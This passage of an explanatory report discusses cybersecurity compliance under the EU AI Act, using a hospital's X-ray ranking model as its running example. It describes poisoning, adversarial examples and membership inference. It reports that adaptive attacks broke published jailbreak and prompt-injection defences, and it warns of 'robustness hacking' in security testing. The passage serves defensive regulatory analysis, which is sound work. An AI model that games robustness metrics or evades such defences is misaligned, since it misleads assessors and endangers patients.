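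The third route depends on certification schemes under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The first scheme, EUCC, was adopted in 2024 and certifies products such as smart cards and network equipment. The vendor could use a certificate for the hardware that stores its encryption keys to support part of its case for compliance, but the certificate would not show whether someone had poisoned the ranking model.

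The Cybersecurity Act's wider definition of cybersecurity includes accidents. Nolte and colleagues argue that this definition seems to apply to the AI Act too, because Article 42(2) accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act. The wording is inconsistent, as they say, but a certificate creates a presumption of compliance only "in so far as" it covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A certificate that also covered power cuts would go further than necessary, and one that covered only power cuts would not help against attackers. The provider should therefore check what a certificate covers, whichever definition its scheme uses.

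Who checks compliance depends on the product. For most systems in Annex III, including recruitment tools, the provider assesses its own compliance before the sale. The ranking system is a medical device that requires an independent assessment, which must cover Article 15. For some other products, sector laws let a manufacturer avoid an independent assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, it can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing) that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the cybersecurity standard is delayed, these manufacturers might have to pay for an independent assessment.

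### A European standard that is not harmonised

A provider looking for guidance now may find ETSI EN 304 223, published by ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, with CEN and CENELEC. ETSI first published the requirements in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later turned them into a European Standard. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes the 2025 version, which has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones that a company can track. They span five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

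The name "European Standard" does not make a document a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's standards, and following ETSI's standards does not create a presumption of compliance.

EN 304 223 is still useful, partly because it addresses topics that the CEN and CENELEC draft does not cover. Its principles include identifying, tracking and protecting assets and making people responsible for the system. It also covers the end-of-life phase, which matters for the hospital because an old copy of the ranking model on a discarded server could reveal as much about patients as the current one. A provider that follows EN 304 223 today would have part of the evidence it needs for Article 15, but would still have to show that its measures suit its own product and risks.

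### When the duty begins

The original Act would have applied Article 15 to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The amendment postponed these dates by 16 and 12 months, respectively. The European Union cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools |
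| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as the hospital's ranking system |
| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Publications give different dates for the adoption of the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, because they refer to different steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the law on 8 July, which is its official date. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

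The new dates are fixed. In 2025 the Commission proposed linking them to the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators dropped the link. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, providers will have to comply without it. For nine days in December 2027, recruitment tools will also have to meet Article 15 before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. A provider planning to comply through that Act should have other evidence ready.

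The rules for older systems create a larger gap. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual copy. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its ranking system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the system afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. The medical device rules would still apply, but their general security clauses do not name poisoning or adversarial examples.

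This exemption can discourage improvements. If retraining a model to resist altered X-rays counted as a significant design change, the vendor would have to bring the whole product into line with the Act, which Article 111 would not require if the vendor left the weakness alone. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating in its guidelines that a security repair alone is not a significant change. Until then, a hospital buying a system in 2028 or 2029 should ask when the first copy went on sale and, if that was before August 2028, require protection against these attacks in the contract.

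## How much security is enough, and how can it be shown?

A hospital that requires protection against attacks in a contract has to specify how much. Asking for the maximum would be a mistake, because a defence that makes the ranking model harder to fool can also make it worse at reading ordinary X-rays.

### What adversarial training can cost

In 2018, Madry and colleagues compared two ways of training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs, but only 3.5% of photographs altered by a many-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The defence therefore more than doubled the errors on unaltered photographs, from 4.8% to 12.7%. By 2024, the best published network reached about 94% and 74%, using far more computation and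 a great many artificial training images, but ordinary training still gave better results on unaltered photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether this cost is unavoidable, as Nolte and colleagues note without taking a side. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that it is for some tasks. In their example, one strong feature points to the right answer with probability p, and the attacker can barely change it. Many weak features are almost always right when combined, but tiny changes can reverse them. Any model with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

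δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A model that relied only on the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that a model could be both accurate and resistant on CIFAR-10. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the two closest images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one value, roughly seven times the change that researchers usually allow an attacker. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods. This is compatible with the earlier result, which showed that accuracy and resistance can conflict on some tasks. An early collapsed lung may look much more like a healthy lung than a cat looks like a lorry, so the vendor has to measure on its own images how much accuracy it loses by making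 the model resistant.

The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. Xu and colleagues (2021) found that an adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of ordinary car photographs but only 65% of cat photographs. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. The dataset contains equal numbers of each, and ordinary training did not produce a comparable gap. The study compared classes of object, not groups of patients, but the finding is a reason to check whether the defence reduces accuracy most for conditions that are already hard to see.

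Adversarial training can weaken privacy too, because it makes the model fit slightly altered versions of each training image as well as the image itself. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that defences against adversarial examples raised the advantage of a membership inference attack (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) by up to 4.5 times. Hayes (2020) disputed that this must happen, and identified settings in which the ordinary model overfits more than the adversarially trained one. Which model leaks more depends partly on the amount of training data.

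### Noise that drowns out small groups

Differential privacy adds the same amount of noise to training regardless of which patients the data describes. Suppose 200 of the vendor's 20,000 X-rays are of children, each image's gradient is capped at 1, and the noise has a typical size of 50. The adults' images can together contribute up to 19,800 and the children's up to 200, so the noise is about 0.25% of the adults' maximum signal but 25% of the children's. The model therefore has much more difficulty learning what distinguishes a child's chest from an adult's.

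Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) observed this effect in software that classifies faces by gender. Differentially private training lowered accuracy more for Black people's faces than for white people's, widening an existing gap.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues later got more encouraging results with models trained on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. Private training with ε at about 8 lowered the average AUC for diagnosis (the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one) from about 0.90 to 0.87. It largely did not worsen discrimination by age or sex, although there were signs that performance fell more on difficult diagnoses. The size of the dataset probably helped, so a vendor with a tenth as many images might not get the same result.

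### Watching users, and telling them things

To catch membership inference, the vendor might flag accounts that submit X-rays of people the hospital is not treating. This requires a record of who submitted which patient's image, so the monitor collects sensitive data about the people it should protect. Keeping the record for only a week limits the damage if someone steals it, but the monitor would then miss an attacker who sends three images a month.

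Running the check where the data is already held solves part of the problem. The hospital already holds its patient list, so it can run the comparison on its own servers and tell the vendor only how many images failed to match. A provider whose language model runs in the cloud has fewer options, because detecting an injected instruction requires software to read the text.

Secrecy conflicts with transparency in a similar way. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect it. A statement such as "resistance falls sharply on rotated images" would help an attacker as well as the hospital.

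Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows the whole design except for a secret key. This assumption fits AI imperfectly, because a model has no key that its owner can change after a leak, but it is still a reason not to rely on a defence that works only while it is secret. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of defence, the test conditions and the results, keep the weights and working attacks confidential, and show everything to the assessor.

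Explanations can give away more than scores. Recovering a linear model with 1,000 weights took 1,001 queries in the earlier example. But if the software also shows how strongly each feature influenced the score, it reveals the gradient, and for a linear model

∇ₓ(w · x + b) = w

One such explanation discloses all 1,000 weights. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but a provider can describe these in words without publishing a gradient.

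### Balance and residual risk

Article 9 deals with these conflicts through risk management. Nolte and colleagues explain that it calls for an "appropriate balance" among the measures that fulfil the Act's requirements and allows some risk to remain.

The balance can be calculated roughly for the hospital. Suppose it takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 3.8% show a collapsed lung, as in the Hamburg sample, which makes 1,900. If adversarial training raised the share that the model overlooks from 18% to 20%, it would miss 38 more a year without any attack. If the training also cut the share of attacked X-rays that the model misses from 90% to 50%, it would prevent 0.4 misses per attacked image. It would do more good than harm only if attackers altered more than

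38 / 0.4 = 95

The percentages in this example of yearly X-rays of collapsed lungs are invented, and nobody knows the real number of attacks. An intruder with access to the archive could alter thousands of images automatically, or there may never be an intruder. The calculation favours measures such as a limit on waiting time, which helps against both attacks and ordinary errors.

The risk that remains after such choices is the residual risk. Article 9(5) requires it to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and the second condition can be much harder to meet. A vendor might accept 20 separate hazards, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of seriously harming a patient. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them seriously harms a patient in a given year is about 2%.

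The same paragraph sets an order of preference for dealing with risks. The provider first removes or reduces them through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds measures to control those it cannot remove, and informs and trains deployers. Warning the hospital about a weakness is therefore not enough if the provider could fix it.

No official number defines acceptable risk. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228:2026* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for it but does not specify the levels. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so a vendor that finds a 4% failure rate should not be able to decide afterwards that 5% was the limit.

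### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the vendor's limit is a success rate of 1% per attempt, and its testers make 300 random attempts that all fail. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and the system passes.

Now let the true rate be 0.1%. The system passes a 300-attempt test without a single success about 74% of the time. An attacker with 1,000 independent tries nevertheless succeeds at least once with probability

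1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So the vendor can honestly report a test in which no attack succeeded, even though a patient attacker will probably defeat the system. To show that an attacker with N tries has at most a chance q of succeeding, the vendor needs roughly 3N/q test attempts without a success. For 1,000 tries and a 5% chance, that is about 60,000 attempts. Limiting the attacker's tries usually takes less work. If the software blocks an account after ten failed tries, and the attacker cannot open more accounts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 1%.

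All of this assumes random attempts, which an adaptive attacker does not make. Let πₐ be the share of attack a in the test and pₐ its success rate. The test estimates the average,

Σₐ πₐ · pₐ

whereas the attacker looks for the largest pₐ. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible alterations to an X-ray always works and the rest never do. The average rate is 0.01%, and a random sample of 300 misses the one that works 97% of the time. An attacker who finds it succeeds every time, perhaps at every hospital that uses the product. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent.

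Published defences have repeatedly failed for this reason. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and designed attacks that defeated six completely and a seventh partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took the same approach to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

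An attack success rate means little unless the provider also states what the attacker knew, how much time and computing power they had, how many attempts they could make, and whether they could adapt. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did far worse against an attacker that could practise on the same tasks than against a fixed collection of attacks.

The choice of test cases matters as much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a claim that an app detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population. A security test can mislead in the same way if most of its attacks have no chance of working. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", which means picking the measure that makes a model look most resistant.

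### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Whether one version or product resists known attacks better than another | Resistance to an attack designed for this product |
| Expert attack exercise | That a particular attack works, and roughly how much effort it takes | That no other attack works |
| Mathematical certificate | That no attack of a defined type and size changes a given answer | Anything about other attacks, or whether the answer was right |
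| Monitoring in use | What real attackers try, as far as the monitor can recognise it | That a quiet year was a safe one |

A fixed benchmark is easy to repeat, so the vendor can run it whenever it retrains the model to check whether resistance has dropped. Once a benchmark is public, however, developers can train on it, and a better score may then reflect familiarity with the questions rather than greater resistance.

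Experts who try to break the system give stronger evidence, particularly when they succeed. When they fail, how much that shows depends on their skill and budget. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with prize money and more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence. Two consultants with a week to spend would probably have beaten fewer, and their report might have made the defences look more secure than they were.

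Only a certificate remains valid against an attacker who knows the defence perfectly. However, it covers only the kind of attack it defines, so a guarantee about tiny changes in brightness does not cover a sticker. The vendor should compare the size of the changes the certificate covers with what someone in the hospital's network could do to an image.

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from a monitoring system can be false. If five of the hospital's 50,000 X-rays are altered in a year, a detector that catches 80% of alterations and wrongly flags 1% of genuine images raises four correct alarms and about 500 false ones. A radiology department can handle about ten alarms a week by comparing each flagged image with the scanner's original. At a service that handles millions of requests a day, the same error rate would produce too many alarms to check.

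The vendor gets the most from all four if it uses each for the decision it suits, for example a benchmark for every update and an expert exercise before each major release.

### Can a standard supply objective criteria?

For the ranking system, the five kinds of testing in the draft cybersecurity standard from CEN and CENELEC might work as follows:

- poisoning resistance: the vendor plants false grades in a copy of its training data, and checks whether its screening finds them and how far they change the retrained model;
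- adversarial testing: testers alter X-rays under stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge;
- confidentiality testing: testers count how many training patients they can identify at a low false-positive rate;
- model or algorithm exploitation: testers look for flaws in the model that an attacker could use;
- composite and red-team testing: a group of experts plays the attacker and combines methods, for instance by stealing the weights and then using them to craft an X-ray.

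A further section covers acceptance criteria. According to the contents list, it takes up less than a page, although the document's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal".

Several critics doubt that a general standard can do this, though they wrote about related requirements, not this draft. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that what robustness means depends on the use, the data and the model, so a tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car, for example, but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The paper also finds that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then is highly generic and covers only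 neural networks.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to support correct procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities. They point out that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across uses, and that European standards bodies usually avoid questions of value. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* goes further on fundamental rights, arguing that nobody can certify compliance with them through technical standards because violations depend too much on context and need a judge's decision.

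The draft's criteria apply to a "given" goal, which someone else must set. This narrow scope makes the draft's promise easier to defend. If the vendor declares that an outsider with 100 queries should succeed less than 1% of the time, a standard can specify objectively how to test that, including the number of attempts and the confidence level, but the 1% itself cannot be derived from mathematics. A vendor could still declare an easy goal and meet it.

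Sector-specific rules could narrow that gap. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that general standards define families of tests and leave the targets and acceptance criteria to profiles for each domain. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar division, with a shared repository that providers can update as methods improve. A profile for software that ranks emergency X-rays could limit the share of critical cases that an attacker of stated ability can delay. Someone would still have to choose the limit, but doctors and patients could see and debate it.

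### Who checks the evidence

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two procedures. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines them. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state. It can demand further tests or carry out its own, and as a last resort it can obtain access to the trained model.

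For recruitment tools, which follow the first procedure, the provider chooses the attacks, the attackers' budget and the acceptable rate, and then judges the result. National authorities can challenge it later, but by then the tool may already have rejected applicants. The hospital's ranking system is assessed independently, so someone other than the provider at least reviews those choices.

Common benchmarks would make it harder to choose a test just because it gives good results. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics. It places no duty on providers and does not mention cybersecurity, although Nolte and colleagues expect the benchmarks to help there too. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing these benchmarks.

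### What trial assessments have found

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt by researchers to certify software that reads emotions from faces, using a catalogue of checks from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue gave the evaluation a useful structure, but completing it did not amount to compliance with the Act. It is not a harmonised standard, and it does not replace the legal procedure that leads to an EU declaration of conformity. According to the paper, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is not enough either, because it covers how an organisation manages AI rather than a particular system.

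No harmonised standard for the Act existed when that trial took place. In October 2026 there was still only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. It would now give a provider a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for its model's resistance to attack.

The text of the Act leans towards procedure. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 requirements, each classified by four raters. Only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI. Most required the provider to run a process or produce a document, so an assessor who gave each requirement equal time would spend most of it checking processes and documents. But the number of requirements does not measure their importance, since Article 15(5) contributes only a few of the 87 and could demand more work than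 dozens of the others.

Buscemi and colleagues translated the Act into concrete checks and tried them on a high-risk system from the car industry. They distinguish controls, which cover processes and documents, from tests, which cover the system's behaviour. Their section on robustness and safety contains seven checks, five of them tests. Only one of the seven concerns resistance to attacks, and it requires the assessor to examine "whether adversarial testing is conducted". A vendor could satisfy that literal wording with a test that the model failed. The hospital should ask for the results, the attacker's budget and the threshold that the vendor set beforehand.
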